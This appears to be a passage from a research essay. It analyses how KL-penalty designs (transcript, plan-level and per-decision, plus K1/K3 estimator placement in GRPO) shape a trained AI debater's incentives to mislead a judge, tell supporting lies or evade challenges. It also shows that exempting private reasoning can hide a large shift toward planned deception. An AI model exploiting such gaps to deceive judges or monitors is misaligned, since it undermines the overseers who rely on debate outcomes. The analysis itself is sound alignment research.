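In the three-turn debate of the previous section, the local divergences were 0.1445 nats at the opening and 0.1927 nats at the challenged misleading opening. Alice misleads 10% of the time and Bob challenges 20% of misleading openings, so the transcript-level KL is 0.1445 + 0.02 × 0.1927 = 0.148 nats. The plan-level KL was 0.164 nats.

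The proof works for actions of any size. If an action is a whole message, applying the same argument to its tokens shows that the KL of the message is the expected sum of the KLs at those tokens.

The proof requires Bob's policy to be the same in both debates being compared. Comparing a debate between two trained players with one between two reference players would add a second sum for Bob's departures from the reference. This mistake is easy to make in self-play, where both debaters run on the same weights. A trainer who sums log ratios over the whole transcript without masking Bob's tokens penalizes Alice for what Bob wrote.

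### A single answer

When Alice has no opponent and there are no chance moves, a plan is a complete answer. Opponent reach is then 1 everywhere, so the transcript-level KL equals the plan-level KL.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, describe two ways to model this case. The first treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, with a single KL divergence over answers. The second treats each partial answer as a state and each token as an action, with a KL penalty at every step. They note that the two are equivalent if later steps are not discounted.

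The optimum is therefore the same too, and the token-level view leads to it directly. Let R be the reward for a finished answer and *s* the text so far. The soft value of *s* is

V(*s*) = τ ln Σ ρ(*a*|*s*) exp( V(*sa*)/τ ),

with V equal to R once the answer is complete. The best probability for token *a* is ρ(*a*|*s*) exp( [V(*sa*) − V(*s*)]/τ ). Multiplying these along an answer, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

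π*(answer) = ρ(answer) exp( [R(answer) − V(start)]/τ ).

This is the one-decision formula with whole answers in place of actions. Token-level and sequence-level penalties on a single answer have the same solution, though the choice between them can affect training, for instance by changing the noise in gradient estimates.

The equivalence doesn't hold if later penalties are discounted. With a discount of 0.99 per token, the penalty at the 500th token would have less than 1% of the weight of the penalty at the first, so departures late in an answer would barely be penalized. Brown and colleagues use no discount for language models.

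### Averaging over Bob's replies

With an opponent, the factor *x*(*h*)*y*(*h*) multiplies both the payoff and the penalty at *h*, and so has no effect on Alice's best choice there. She faces the one-decision problem with conditional values. Write W(*h*) for her soft value at *h*, and let *h′* be the information set that follows if she plays *a* and Bob replies *b*:

W(*h*) = τ ln Σ ρ(*a*|*h*) exp( Q(*h*,*a*)/τ ), where Q(*h*,*a*) = Σ σ(*b*|*h*,*a*) W(*h′*).

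If the debate ends before Alice speaks again, her chance of winning replaces W(*h′*). The soft maximum is the same as under the strategy penalty, but here we average the soft values for Bob's possible replies instead of simply summing them.

The difference is large in the earlier example, where Bob makes each of two kinds of challenge after 10% of misleading openings. Evading a challenge raises Alice's chance of winning from 30% to 60%, and the reference evades half the time. With conditional values, her odds of evading are exp(0.3/0.05), or 403 to 1. The soft value of a challenge is 0.565, so the misleading opening is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.565 = 0.513, compared with 0.45 for the honest one.

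| | Strategy penalty | Transcript penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the local KL | *x* | *x* · *y* |
| Values in the exponent | counterfactual | conditional |
| Soft values across Bob's replies | summed | averaged |
| Alice evades a challenge | 65% | 99.8% |
| Alice opens misleadingly | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Merging the two challenges into one that Bob makes 20% of the time would leave every number in the right-hand column unchanged, because an average doesn't depend on how the replies are grouped, as long as Alice's payoffs and the reference are the same after each reply. Under the strategy penalty, the same merger raised her rate of evasion from 65% to 77%. So a trainer who uses the transcript penalty doesn't have to decide which of Bob's thousands of phrasings count as the same objection.

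The formula for a single answer holds for one message at a time, given the exchange so far and with the right soft values in the exponent, but not for whole debates. Applied to whole transcripts, it would give the distribution T_ρ(*z*) exp(R(*z*)/τ), normalized. That would also reweight Bob's choices, which Alice doesn't control. In the example, she does better when Bob challenges than when he accepts, so the formula would raise the share of misleading openings he challenges from the actual 20% to 48%.

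### Crediting a player with its opponent's KL

So far Bob's strategy has been fixed. Once both players learn, we must choose which departures to penalize each player for. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) worked out two answers in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, while trying to stop self-play from cycling. They studied follow the regularized leader, a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights in continuous time. If a zero-sum game's equilibrium mixes over all the actions, play under these rules keeps returning close to where it started instead of converging.

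Their remedy is to change the reward. In the zero-sum version, Alice pays τ times the log ratio at each of her own moves and receives τ times the log ratio at each of Bob's. Her expected reward is then

U − τ KL_A + τ KL_B,

where U is her payoff and both KLs are transcript-level. Bob's reward is exactly the negative of this, so the game stays zero-sum. They show that it has a single equilibrium, which learning approaches exponentially fast. It isn't the equilibrium of the original game, and a larger τ both speeds up learning and moves the equilibrium further. (Their symbol for τ is η, and the reference can be any policy that gives every action some probability.)

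When the transcript is public, a single value function covers both players. It takes a soft maximum at Alice's decisions, as before, and a soft minimum at Bob's, −τ ln Σ ρ(*b*|*h*) exp(−*v*/τ), where *v* is the value to Alice after Bob's reply *b*.

The credit for Bob's departures also changes Alice's incentives earlier in the debate. Suppose she can choose a plain or an awkward opening, both equally likely under the reference. After the plain opening, each side wins half the time whatever Bob says. After the awkward one, Bob wins 60% of the time if he uses an argument that has a 1% probability under his reference, and 20% otherwise. With τ = 0.05, he uses the rare argument 97% of the time. He wins 59% of these debates but incurs an average penalty of about 0.22.

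If Alice is penalized only for her own departures from the reference policy, the awkward opening is worth 0.41 to her and the plain one 0.5, so she uses the awkward one 15% of the time. If she also receives Bob's penalty of 0.22 as reward, the awkward opening is worth 0.63 and she uses it 93% of the time, which increases her reward even though she loses more debates.

The effect on honesty depends on whether the rare argument is true. If it is a true refutation that the reference seldom finds, Alice earns a bonus for openings whose flaws are hard to point out. If it is a lie, she earns a bonus for provoking Bob into lying. A developer wants neither incentive, and I don't see an easy way to remove them while keeping the credit, which keeps the game zero-sum.

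Perolat and colleagues wanted to solve games, so they didn't need to stay near ρ. To reach an exact equilibrium, they solve the penalized game, make its solution the new reference and repeat. They prove that this converges to an equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium of that game gives every action positive probability. In debate, this method would penalize departures from the honest reference ρ only in the first iteration.

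### Dividing by opponent reach

In the other version, Alice is penalized only for her own moves, but the trainer divides each log ratio by the opponent reach *y*(*h*). A debate passes through *h* with probability *x*(*h*)*y*(*h*), so after the division the expected penalty at *h* has weight *x*(*h*), and the total is the plan-level KL. At a single decision, the strategy penalty is therefore a transcript penalty with temperature τ/*y*(*h*). In the example with two challenges, *y* is 0.1 at each, so the temperature there is 0.5. The odds of evading fall from exp(6) to exp(0.6), which is the 65% probability in the table.

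When information is hidden, an information set may contain several histories that Alice can't tell apart. Perolat and colleagues allow division by the reach of either the history or the whole information set. Only the information set's reach gives the plan-level KL exactly, because dividing by each history's own reach counts the local KL once for every history in the set.

The division raises the guaranteed rate of convergence to the equilibrium from τζ to τ, where ζ is the lowest opponent reach at any information set across the strategies that learning might pass through. If Bob might challenge as rarely as one time in fifty, the guaranteed rate without the division is fifty times lower.

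But it is hard to use with sampled debates, as Perolat and colleagues point out. In a debate between language models, *y* is the product of the probabilities of every token Bob has written. If he writes 100 tokens with an average surprisal of half a nat, *y* is exp(−50), and the trainer would have to multiply Alice's next log ratio by about 5 × 10^21. A literal plan-level penalty would therefore keep her policy very close to the reference after almost any wording of Bob's reply.

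Some game solvers also weight by both players' reach because sampling is difficult otherwise. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* introduces a "bidilated" regularizer that does this, with the same zero-sum bookkeeping as above. Its algorithm estimates values from ordinary playthroughs and makes every player explore a little so that play can reach every information set. Learning rates are higher for later decisions, so early decisions change slowly while later ones adjust. In the board game Stratego, a playthrough visits at most about 4,000 information sets, while a standard alternative that samples only one side's moves would have to visit more than 10^200 per iteration. The algorithm is guaranteed only to come close to the regularized equilibrium at some point during training, and the last strategy may not be the one that does.

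### When each debater pays only for itself

Language-model training usually follows a simpler rule, penalizing each player for its own tokens without crediting it for its opponent's penalty. Under the strategy penalty, this would make no difference. Alice's plan-level KL depends only on her own strategy, so adding it to Bob's payoff can't change which strategies are best for him, and the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. The uniqueness proof in the previous section relied on this equivalence.

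The transcript-level KL depends on Bob as well, because he influences which of Alice's decisions the debate reaches. If each player pays only for itself, their expected rewards add up to

1 − τ (KL_A + KL_B),

which is not constant. Both players now have some interest in avoiding exchanges in which both would depart from the reference, and the uniqueness proof no longer applies.

With a public transcript and alternating turns, the game still has only one equilibrium. At the last decision, the speaker faces a one-decision problem with a unique solution. That fixes the value of the position for both players, so the decision before it is also a one-decision problem with known values, and so on back to the opening. A solver only has to track two value functions, one for each player.

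The marginal penalty for reducing the probability of an action that the reference uses grows without limit as that probability goes to zero, so each player keeps every action at some positive probability. Play therefore reaches every position with positive probability, which leaves no unreached positions where an equilibrium could involve odd behavior.

If the debaters speak simultaneously, uniqueness can fail. Suppose each picks one of two topics without seeing the other's choice, and the reference picks each topic half the time. If the topics match, the debate ends and each debater has an even chance of winning. If they don't match, each debater makes one more statement, and lying in it raises the liar's chance of winning by 0.3. As in the earlier single-lie example, the reference lies 1% of the time and τ is 0.05, so each debater lies 80% of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.16. The effects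 of the lies cancel out on average, so each debater gets 0.34 from a mismatch and 0.5 from a match.

This game has three equilibria: both debaters pick the first topic about 95% of the time, both pick the second about 95% of the time, or both pick at random. The random equilibrium leads to a mismatch, and so probably to lying, in half of debates, compared with about one in ten for the other two. Under the zero-sum bookkeeping, the payments cancel and a mismatch is worth the same 0.5 as a match, so picking at random is the only equilibrium.

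In this example, the debaters' shared interest in exchanges with low penalties happens to reduce lying. The same interest could also increase lying, if Bob leaves a false claim unchallenged because arguing about it would require both sides to depart from the reference.

### Private reasoning

Current debaters often reason privately before they write, and a trainer has to decide whether the penalty covers that reasoning. Let *c* be the private reasoning and *m* the visible message. The chain rule gives

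KL(*c*, *m*) = KL(*m*) + the average over messages of KL(*c* | *m*).

Here each KL compares the trained debater with the reference. The last term is never negative, so the KL on visible messages is at most the KL on messages and reasoning together.

For a single message whose reward depends only on what the judge sees, the extra term vanishes at the optimum. The best joint policy is proportional to ρ(*c*,*m*) exp(R(*m*)/τ). Summing over *c* gives a message policy proportional to ρ(*m*) exp(R(*m*)/τ), which is also the best policy under a penalty on messages alone. Penalizing the reasoning too therefore doesn't make the messages more honest. It does keep the distribution of reasoning behind each message the same as under the reference, which might matter to someone who monitors the reasoning.

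Exempting the reasoning tokens is riskier because the remaining penalty can miss a large change in behaviour. Computing the probability of a message by itself would require summing over all the reasoning that could have led to it, so in practice masking the reasoning leaves a penalty on the message *given* the reasoning. Suppose the reference plans to mislead one time in a hundred and always writes a misleading message when it does. A debater that always plans to mislead, and then writes what the reference would write from the same plan, incurs no penalty, even though its visible behaviour has moved by ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

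### What published training runs do

None of the training runs below compares a transcript penalty with a plan-level or per-decision one, or the zero-sum bookkeeping with the simpler kind. The survey *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes debate and self-play training in general as using either policy-gradient updates or KL-constrained objectives that keep each new generation close to the previous one. Such a constraint, like the penalty in mirror descent, limits only the size of each step.

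Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters with a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm. The rewards they list are the judge's votes, a penalty for exceeding the word limit and a penalty for bad formatting. They list no KL term. The penalties apply only to the player at fault, so even this game is not exactly constant-sum. To train a turn, they hold the earlier turns fixed and sample several alternative responses. They also mention a 2024 project by Arnesen and co-workers that trained debaters by direct preference optimization. That method derives its loss from the single-answer formula above, so it includes a reference model and a temperature.

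*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of a KL setting, though for a related game. One model learns both to write deceptive prompts and to respond to them safely. Some prompts disguise harmful requests, and others make harmless requests look harmful. The transcript penalty for each role is 0.01 times the log ratio at that role's own tokens only, with the initial checkpoint as the reference. The log ratios cover everything the role generates, including its hidden reasoning, so the reasoning appears to be penalized too.

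A temperature of 0.01 is low. By the one-decision formula, the odds of a change that gains 0.3 in reward would rise by a factor of exp(30), or about 10^13, at the optimum. Training ran for only 200 steps at a very small learning rate, which may be the main reason the model stayed near its starting point.

Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. Their implemented rewards also contain terms that aren't zero-sum, for formatting and for keeping a prompt's original intent. They treat these terms as soft constraints, and argue that the solution approaches that of the constrained zero-sum game as their weight grows. The argument doesn't cover the KL penalty and can't easily be extended to it, because increasing its weight moves the solution back toward the initial checkpoint.

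Their results also suggest that a transcript penalty may do little outside the transcripts that training produces. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, a 14-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 36.9% before training to 21.0% after self-play with hidden reasoning. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers brought it back to 38.1%. Self-play without the reasoning template gave 37.7%, so the template probably contributed to the drop. Still, the penalty weights each decision by the probability of reaching it in training, so it gives no weight to prompts that never come up in training.

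## Penalizing each decision on its own: agent quantal response and KL terms in the loss

Unlike the strategy and transcript penalties, a stand-alone penalty on each decision gives a debater no reason, when it opens, to allow for the penalties it will incur later. Game theorists studied this rule in the 1990s as a model of imperfect play, and one of the most common methods for training language models is close to it.

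### A separate agent at every decision

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended quantal response equilibrium to games with several moves. Their agent quantal response equilibrium treats a player as a team of agents, one for each information set, who share the player's payoff but choose separately. Each agent follows the logit rule and expects all the others to do the same. With a reference policy, the condition at every information set *h* is

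π(*a*|*h*) = ρ(*a*|*h*) exp( Q(*h*,*a*)/τ ) / Z(*h*),

where Q(*h*,*a*) is the ordinary conditional value: Alice's chance of winning after *a*, given how she and Bob will actually play from there. The condition applies however rarely play reaches *h*. McKelvey and Palfrey call this a statistical version of sequential rationality, the requirement that a player choose well from every point in the game onwards.

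The transcript penalty leads to the same formula with a different Q. Under the stand-alone penalty, the value that a decision passes back to earlier ones is

U(*h*) = Σ π(*a*|*h*) Q(*h*,*a*),

whereas the soft-value recursion passes back

W(*h*) = τ ln Z(*h*) = Σ π(*a*|*h*) Q(*h*,*a*) − τ KL( π(·|*h*) ‖ ρ(·|*h*) ).

The two penalties give identical play at Alice's last decision. At earlier decisions, the stand-alone penalty overvalues a position because it leaves out the penalties she will incur later. The error is largest where she will later depart furthest from the reference.

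This makes little difference in the earlier example with two kinds of challenge, because Bob challenges only a fifth of misleading openings and Alice seldom has to evade. She opens misleadingly 3.9% of the time under the stand-alone penalty and 3.4% under the transcript penalty. The stand-alone penalty also removes two of the three equilibria in the game where debaters pick topics simultaneously. Mismatched topics lead to penalties for lying, but neither debater considers those penalties when picking a topic, so both pick at random.

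A trainer can end up with this rule without intending to. Sokota and colleagues note that, for a single player, agent quantal response is the fixed point of expected SARSA, a standard learning method, if the policy is a softmax over the learned values. Those values estimate future reward under the current policy. If the trainer fits them to the judge's verdicts alone and adds a KL term only when updating the policy, later penalties don't affect earlier decisions.

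### A false opening that needs a second lie

Suppose Alice's honest opening is worth 0.5. Her false opening is worth 1 if she follows it with a supporting lie and 0 if she doesn't. The reference opens falsely 1% of the time and, after a false opening, tells the supporting lie 1% of the time. The temperature is 0.2.

After a false opening, lying gains 1, which multiplies the odds of the supporting lie by exp(5), or 148. Alice therefore tells it 60% of the time under either penalty. Her KL divergence at that decision is 2.09 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.42.

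Under the stand-alone penalty, the false opening looks worth 0.60, or 0.10 more than the honest one. This multiplies the reference odds of choosing it by exp(0.5), or about 1.6, so she opens falsely 1.6% of the time. Under the transcript penalty, the false opening is worth 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18, well below the honest opening's 0.50, so she chooses it 0.2% of the time, less often than under the reference.

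The gap between the two depends strongly on the temperature:

| τ | False opening, stand-alone penalty | False opening, transcript penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 69% |

The stand-alone penalty ignores penalties on later decisions. At τ = 0.5 this matters little, because Alice rarely tells the supporting lie. At τ = 0.1 she almost always tells it, so the false opening is valued at 0.996 under the stand-alone penalty but only 0.54 once the later penalty is subtracted.

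Ignoring later penalties can also help honesty. With the payoffs swapped, the false opening is worth a flat 0.5, while the honest opening wins only if Alice follows it with a true argument that the reference finds 1% of the time. At τ = 0.2, she opens falsely 0.6% of the time under the stand-alone penalty and 4.7% under the transcript penalty. The transcript penalty discourages her from choosing a position she can defend only with an unusual argument, which here is the honest one. Compared with the transcript penalty, the stand-alone penalty favours whichever opening needs more unusual play later, true or false.

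The result also depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. If Alice writes the false claim and its supporting lie in a single message, a trainer could treat the message as one decision. Alice would then choose among three complete messages and make the false claim 0.2% of the time. Treating the same message as two decisions raises this to 1.6%. McKelvey and Palfrey found that agent quantal response systematically violates the invariance principle, which holds that redrawing a game tree shouldn't change play if the plans and payoffs stay the same. The strategy penalty was sensitive to how finely Bob's replies are divided, whereas the per-decision penalty is sensitive to how finely Alice's own moves are divided. Language models are usually trained one token at a time, which makes each token a separate decision.

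### Magnetic mirror descent

One learning rule can lead to the plan-level equilibrium, the agent equilibrium or a transcript-level equilibrium, depending on the form in which it stores strategies and the values it receives. In magnetic mirror descent, the method of Sokota and colleagues, a player with current policy π_t and values Q_t moves to the policy that maximizes

Σ π(*a*) Q_t(*a*) − τ KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

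The last term limits the size of the step, as in ordinary mirror descent, and the middle term pulls towards the fixed reference, which they call the magnet. Solving for the maximum gives

π_{t+1} ∝ [ π_t ρ^{τη} exp(η Q_t) ]^{1/(1+τη)}.

To find where this stops, set π_{t+1} equal to π_t. The step size cancels and π ∝ ρ exp(Q/τ) remains, the familiar one-decision formula.

With two actions and fixed values, the gap between the log odds and their final value shrinks by a factor of 1 + τη each round. In the single-lie example (a gain of 0.3, a 1% reference rate, τ = 0.05 and a step size of η = 1), the gap halves about every 14 rounds. The rate of lying approaches 80% and stays there, which it would not do under plain mirror descent.

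When both players learn, their values change and the steps must be smaller. In a one-shot zero-sum game with payoffs no larger than 1, the guarantee requires the step size η to be no larger than the penalty weight τ. At η = τ, the divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ² per round. It is therefore guaranteed to halve within 18 rounds at τ = 0.2, but only within 278 rounds at τ = 0.05, so a weaker penalty also makes the guaranteed convergence slower.

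The method has two versions for games with several moves. The sequence-form version updates a player's whole vector of sequence probabilities and measures distance with dilated entropy. Sokota and colleagues proved that it converges exponentially fast to the quantal response equilibrium over plans, which is the solution under the strategy penalty. The behavioural version applies the update separately at each information set, using conditional values. Its fixed points are agent quantal response equilibria, but Sokota and colleagues had no proof that it converges to them.

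The behavioural version can also have other fixed points, depending on what the values include. If they include a player's own later penalties and a credit for its opponent's, the fixed point is the equilibrium of the zero-sum transcript penalty that Perolat and colleagues studied. The update rule stays the same, so one also has to know what went into the values to tell which penalty a policy is trained under.

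### Results on small games

Sokota and colleagues tested both versions on four small games with hidden information: Kuhn poker, a 2×2 form of the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's stones, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and Leduc poker. They have between 54 and 9,300 positions, not counting final positions or chance events. The magnet was uniform, so the experiments tested an entropy bonus and did not test an honest reference.

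In the two smallest games, the team compared the sequence-form version with exact plan-level solutions from Gambit, a game-theory package. The divergence fell exponentially, and faster at higher temperatures. Gambit couldn't find the plan-level equilibrium in the two larger games, so the team measured how much each player could still gain in the regularized game. This gain also fell exponentially.

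The behavioural version, with a step size of τ/10, converged to Gambit's agent equilibrium in all four games at every temperature tested. Its progress was uneven from round to round but roughly exponential over long stretches. The version with zero-sum penalties in its values behaved similarly. These results are encouraging for the cases without a proof, though the largest game is tiny compared with a debate.

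All of these runs used an exact value for every information set in every round. In sampled play, training updates a decision only when play reaches it. Sokota and colleagues imitated this by multiplying the step size at each information set by the probability of reaching it. That probability cancels out of the fixed point, so the weighting slows learning at rarely reached decisions without changing the policy they approach. In Leduc poker, the weighted version used a step size 500 times as large as the unweighted one to stay competitive. A debater may therefore finish training with its common openings close to equilibrium and its replies to rare challenges hardly changed from the reference policy.

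They also lowered the temperature during training, or let the magnet slowly follow the policy, to approach an unregularized Nash equilibrium. Both variants were competitive with counterfactual regret minimization, a standard poker solver, though an improved form of that solver did best. In Leduc poker, their method needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach the accuracy that Perolat and colleagues' method reached after 200,000.

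For two games too large to compute exact values, they implemented magnetic mirror descent by modifying PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained a separate opponent to beat each finished policy. A policy's score is that opponent's average winnings, so lower is better, and 1 means the opponent always wins. After 10 million training steps, magnetic mirror descent scored 0.20 in a 3×3 version of Hex and 0.15 in a form of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, while ordinary PPO scored 1.00 and 0.90. But the team tuned the temperature and step size of their own method and left PPO at its default settings. The true scores may also be worse, because a trained opponent can miss weaknesses.

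### A KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

In language-model training, the choice between a transcript penalty and a stand-alone one can come down to where a line of code adds the KL estimate. Write ℓ_t = ln( π/ρ ) for the log ratio at the token that Alice sampled at step *t*. If the trainer subtracts τℓ_t from her reward, the policy-gradient update treats it like any other reward. The penalty's contribution to the update for her token at step *t* is then proportional to

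( ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T ) ∇ ln π( token *t* ),

where the sum includes only her tokens. Earlier log ratios drop out because the later choice can't affect them. Later ones stay, so a false opening gets part of the blame for the supporting lie. On average, this update follows the exact gradient of the transcript-level KL.

The alternative is to add the KL estimate to the loss and differentiate it. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so the gradient leaves out the policy's effect on which tokens are sampled, and therefore on which prefixes (the text so far) the model conditions on next. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers.

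The consequences depend on the estimator. The simplest one, often called K1, is ℓ_t itself. It is correct on average as an estimate of KL(π‖ρ), but its derivative is ∇ ln π, which averages to

Σ π(*a*) ∇ ln π(*a*) = ∇ Σ π(*a*) = 0.

A trainer who puts K1 in the loss therefore adds noise and no penalty at all, whatever the coefficient.

The usual choice is a less noisy estimator called K3. With *r* = ρ/π at the sampled token, it equals *r* − 1 − ln *r*. The extra term *r* − 1 averages to zero, so K3 is also a correct estimate of KL(π‖ρ). Its derivative, however, is

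−*r* ∇ ln π + ∇ ln π,

and averaging over tokens from π leaves −Σ ρ(*a*) ∇ ln π(*a*), which is the gradient of KL(ρ‖π). The two distributions have changed places. Tang and Munos point out that all of the regularization comes from the term *r* − 1, whose only purpose was to reduce noise.

K3 in the loss is part of the original recipe for GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the others. It combines two changes to the transcript penalty, since it reverses the direction of the KL and ignores penalties on later tokens. (Half the square of ℓ_t, an estimator called K2, behaves differently. It is biased as an estimate of the divergence, but its derivative is correct on average for KL(π‖ρ) at one decision. In the loss, it removes the first problem and leaves the second.)

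### The fixed point of the GRPO penalty

Suppose that the policy is a table which can be adjusted separately at every prefix, that rewards are not rescaled, and that training runs until the average update is zero. At a prefix *h*, the reward part of the update pushes towards tokens with high conditional values Q(*h*,*a*). The K3 part pulls towards ρ. Both occur with the same frequency, the probability of visiting *h*, so that factor cancels. The policy at *h* then maximizes

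Σ π(*a*) Q(*a*) − τ KL(ρ‖π).

With a multiplier λ as in the one-decision derivation, the derivative condition is Q(*a*) + τ ρ(*a*)/π(*a*) = λ, which gives

π(*a*) = τ ρ(*a*) / ( λ − Q(*a*) ),

with λ larger than every Q(*a*). Tang and Munos give this solution for a single decision. At a prefix in a longer text, the conditional value replaces the reward, and it contains no later penalties.

Like agent quantal response, a KL(ρ‖π) penalty in the loss applies to each decision separately, but it does much less to discourage a lie that is rare under ρ. KL(π‖ρ) penalizes making a rare choice common, while KL(ρ‖π) mainly penalizes making a common choice rare. Under KL(ρ‖π), the debater can therefore lie often as long as it still gives some honest replies. The table gives the probability of a lie that gains 0.3, as in the single-decision example.

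| Reference lies | KL(π‖ρ), τ = 0.05 | KL(ρ‖π), τ = 0.05 | KL(π‖ρ), τ = 0.1 | KL(ρ‖π), τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 84% | 17% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29% | 83% | 2.0% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9% | 83% | 0.2% | 67% |

When the gain is well above the temperature, the share of honest replies under KL(ρ‖π) is close to τ divided by the gain, almost regardless of how honest the reference was. Making the reference more honest would therefore do little to make the debater more honest. In the false-opening example with τ = 0.2, Alice now tells the supporting lie 80% of the time instead of 60%. She opens falsely 36% of the time, compared with 1.6% under the stand-alone penalty in the usual direction and 0.2% under the transcript penalty. Reversing the direction accounts for most of the increase over the transcript penalty.

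KL(ρ‖π) does preserve more honest replies at very low temperatures. At τ = 0.02, with the reference that lies once in a hundred, 6.6% of replies are still honest, compared with fewer than one in a thousand under KL(π‖ρ). But these remaining honest replies can be hard to maintain when training relies on sampling. With a coefficient of 0.001, which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, the formula leaves about one honest reply in 300. K3 gives that reply about 300 times the weight of an ordinary sample, so the pull towards honesty comes from a few heavily weighted samples.

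### Where the comparison with agent quantal response breaks down

The formula for agent quantal response needs KL(π‖ρ). A trainer could get it from K2 in the loss, or by computing the KL over the whole vocabulary at each visited prefix. Even then, each token would be its own agent, so a penalty at the end of a sentence would not affect how the sentence starts.

A language model uses the same parameters at every prefix, so an update at one prefix changes its behaviour at many others, and the local conditions may not all be achievable at once. An agent quantal response equilibrium specifies a reply at every information set, but sampled training doesn't directly update the model at prefixes that never come up.

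GRPO also changes the effective temperature, because it divides each answer's reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. This has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by that standard deviation. If a debater wins half of the sampled debates on a question, the effective temperature is half the nominal one. If it wins 1% or 99% of them, the effective temperature is about a tenth of the nominal one. The penalty is therefore weakest on questions where a debater nearly always wins or nearly always loses, including those where it has just discovered a rare winning lie.

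### How much the direction matters in practice

Tang and Munos confirmed the reversed direction on a toy problem with 100 possible answers. Training with K3 in the loss converged to the solution for KL(ρ‖π). Larger samples brought the result closer to that solution but no closer to the intended one.

The difference nearly disappeared in an ordinary fine-tuning run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a KL coefficient of 0.001. K3 in the loss and an estimator with the correct direction reached similar training rewards for a given divergence from the reference. They attribute this to the model staying close to the reference, where the two directions are nearly equal. To test larger divergences, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL alone. K3 in the loss made little progress on the intended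 divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and gradients that also counted later tokens reduced it faster.

A rare lie can reveal the difference between the two directions of KL sooner than an average over all tokens would suggest. When Alice raises her rate of misleading openings from 1% to 10%, KL(π‖ρ) at that decision is 0.14 nats, but KL(ρ‖π) is only 0.07. If most of her other tokens stay near the reference, the total could still look small.

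Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the placements more systematically in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with K1 or K3 placed in the reward or in the loss, at four coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They tested the models on other mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
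|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable | No penalty on average; some runs unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse | Token-level KL(ρ‖π); stable |

Training with K3 in the reward collapsed at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance, and their formula for the bias suggests a more specific reason. At a single decision, the average update reduces KL(π‖ρ) − KL(ρ‖π). The subtracted term grows without limit as the policy's probability of any choice that the reference makes approaches zero, so the penalty rewards the policy for dropping the reference's behaviour. Adding K3 to the loss as well cancels the subtracted term. Training with K3 in both places was stable and scored better than with K3 in the loss alone.

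K1 in the reward, the transcript penalty, gave better results than K3 in the loss, the other stable choice in the main comparison. At a coefficient of 0.05, the relative gains for Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For Llama, they were 16% and 4%. The team measured divergence and entropy during training but couldn't explain the advantage from either.

These scores measure accuracy, and a more accurate model isn't necessarily closer to the reference. Larger coefficients made both models less accurate, and training without a KL penalty did best in a separate experiment on predicting what code does. The more useful result for a developer who wants the penalty to preserve honesty is that two of the four placements failed to apply a working penalty, even though both estimators are correct on average.

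Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which the model learns from answers that older versions of itself wrote. None of the four placements gives a correct gradient in that setting. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilized runs that failed without a penalty, and K1 in the reward again scored higher on the final tests.

### When the penalty only delays the decline

A correctly placed KL penalty may still be too weak to preserve useful behaviour over a long training run. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that kept improving on its training problems while getting worse on new ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty until its accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked, then resumed training from that checkpoint with a KL penalty in the loss, using the checkpoint as the reference.

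Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a coefficient of 1 prevented it but also kept the model from improving. After 100 further steps, higher coefficients had sharply reduced KL(π‖ρ), but KL(ρ‖π) remained much larger. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model had narrowed to a few shortcuts among the reference's solutions. KL(π‖ρ) penalizes this narrowing only lightly because the remaining solutions were already plausible under the reference.

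That explanation fits only some of their runs. The main results use K3 in the loss, which by Tang and Munos's derivation acts as a penalty on KL(ρ‖π) at each visited prefix and should therefore protect the reference's other choices. The team saw the same pattern with K2, which penalizes the KL in the intended direction. A likelier cause in both cases is that the estimators act only on text the current model produces. Once the model stops beginning a certain kind of solution, training no longer visits the prefixes where that solution would continue, so neither estimator can preserve it there.

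For each problem, their remedy adds one correct answer from the reference model to the group of answers the current model learns from. They also change the training objective to treat the data as coming from a mixture of the two models, and they periodically replace the reference with the current model. In their runs, accuracy on new problems kept rising instead of collapsing.

Applying this to debate would be harder. Mathematics answers can be checked automatically, so the added examples are known to be correct. A debate trainer would have to rely on the judge to choose them, and if the judge rewards a misleading argument, the added examples could include it. Replacing the reference during training would also discard the honest model the penalty was meant to keep the debater close to.

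## How each penalty shapes play after an unlikely move

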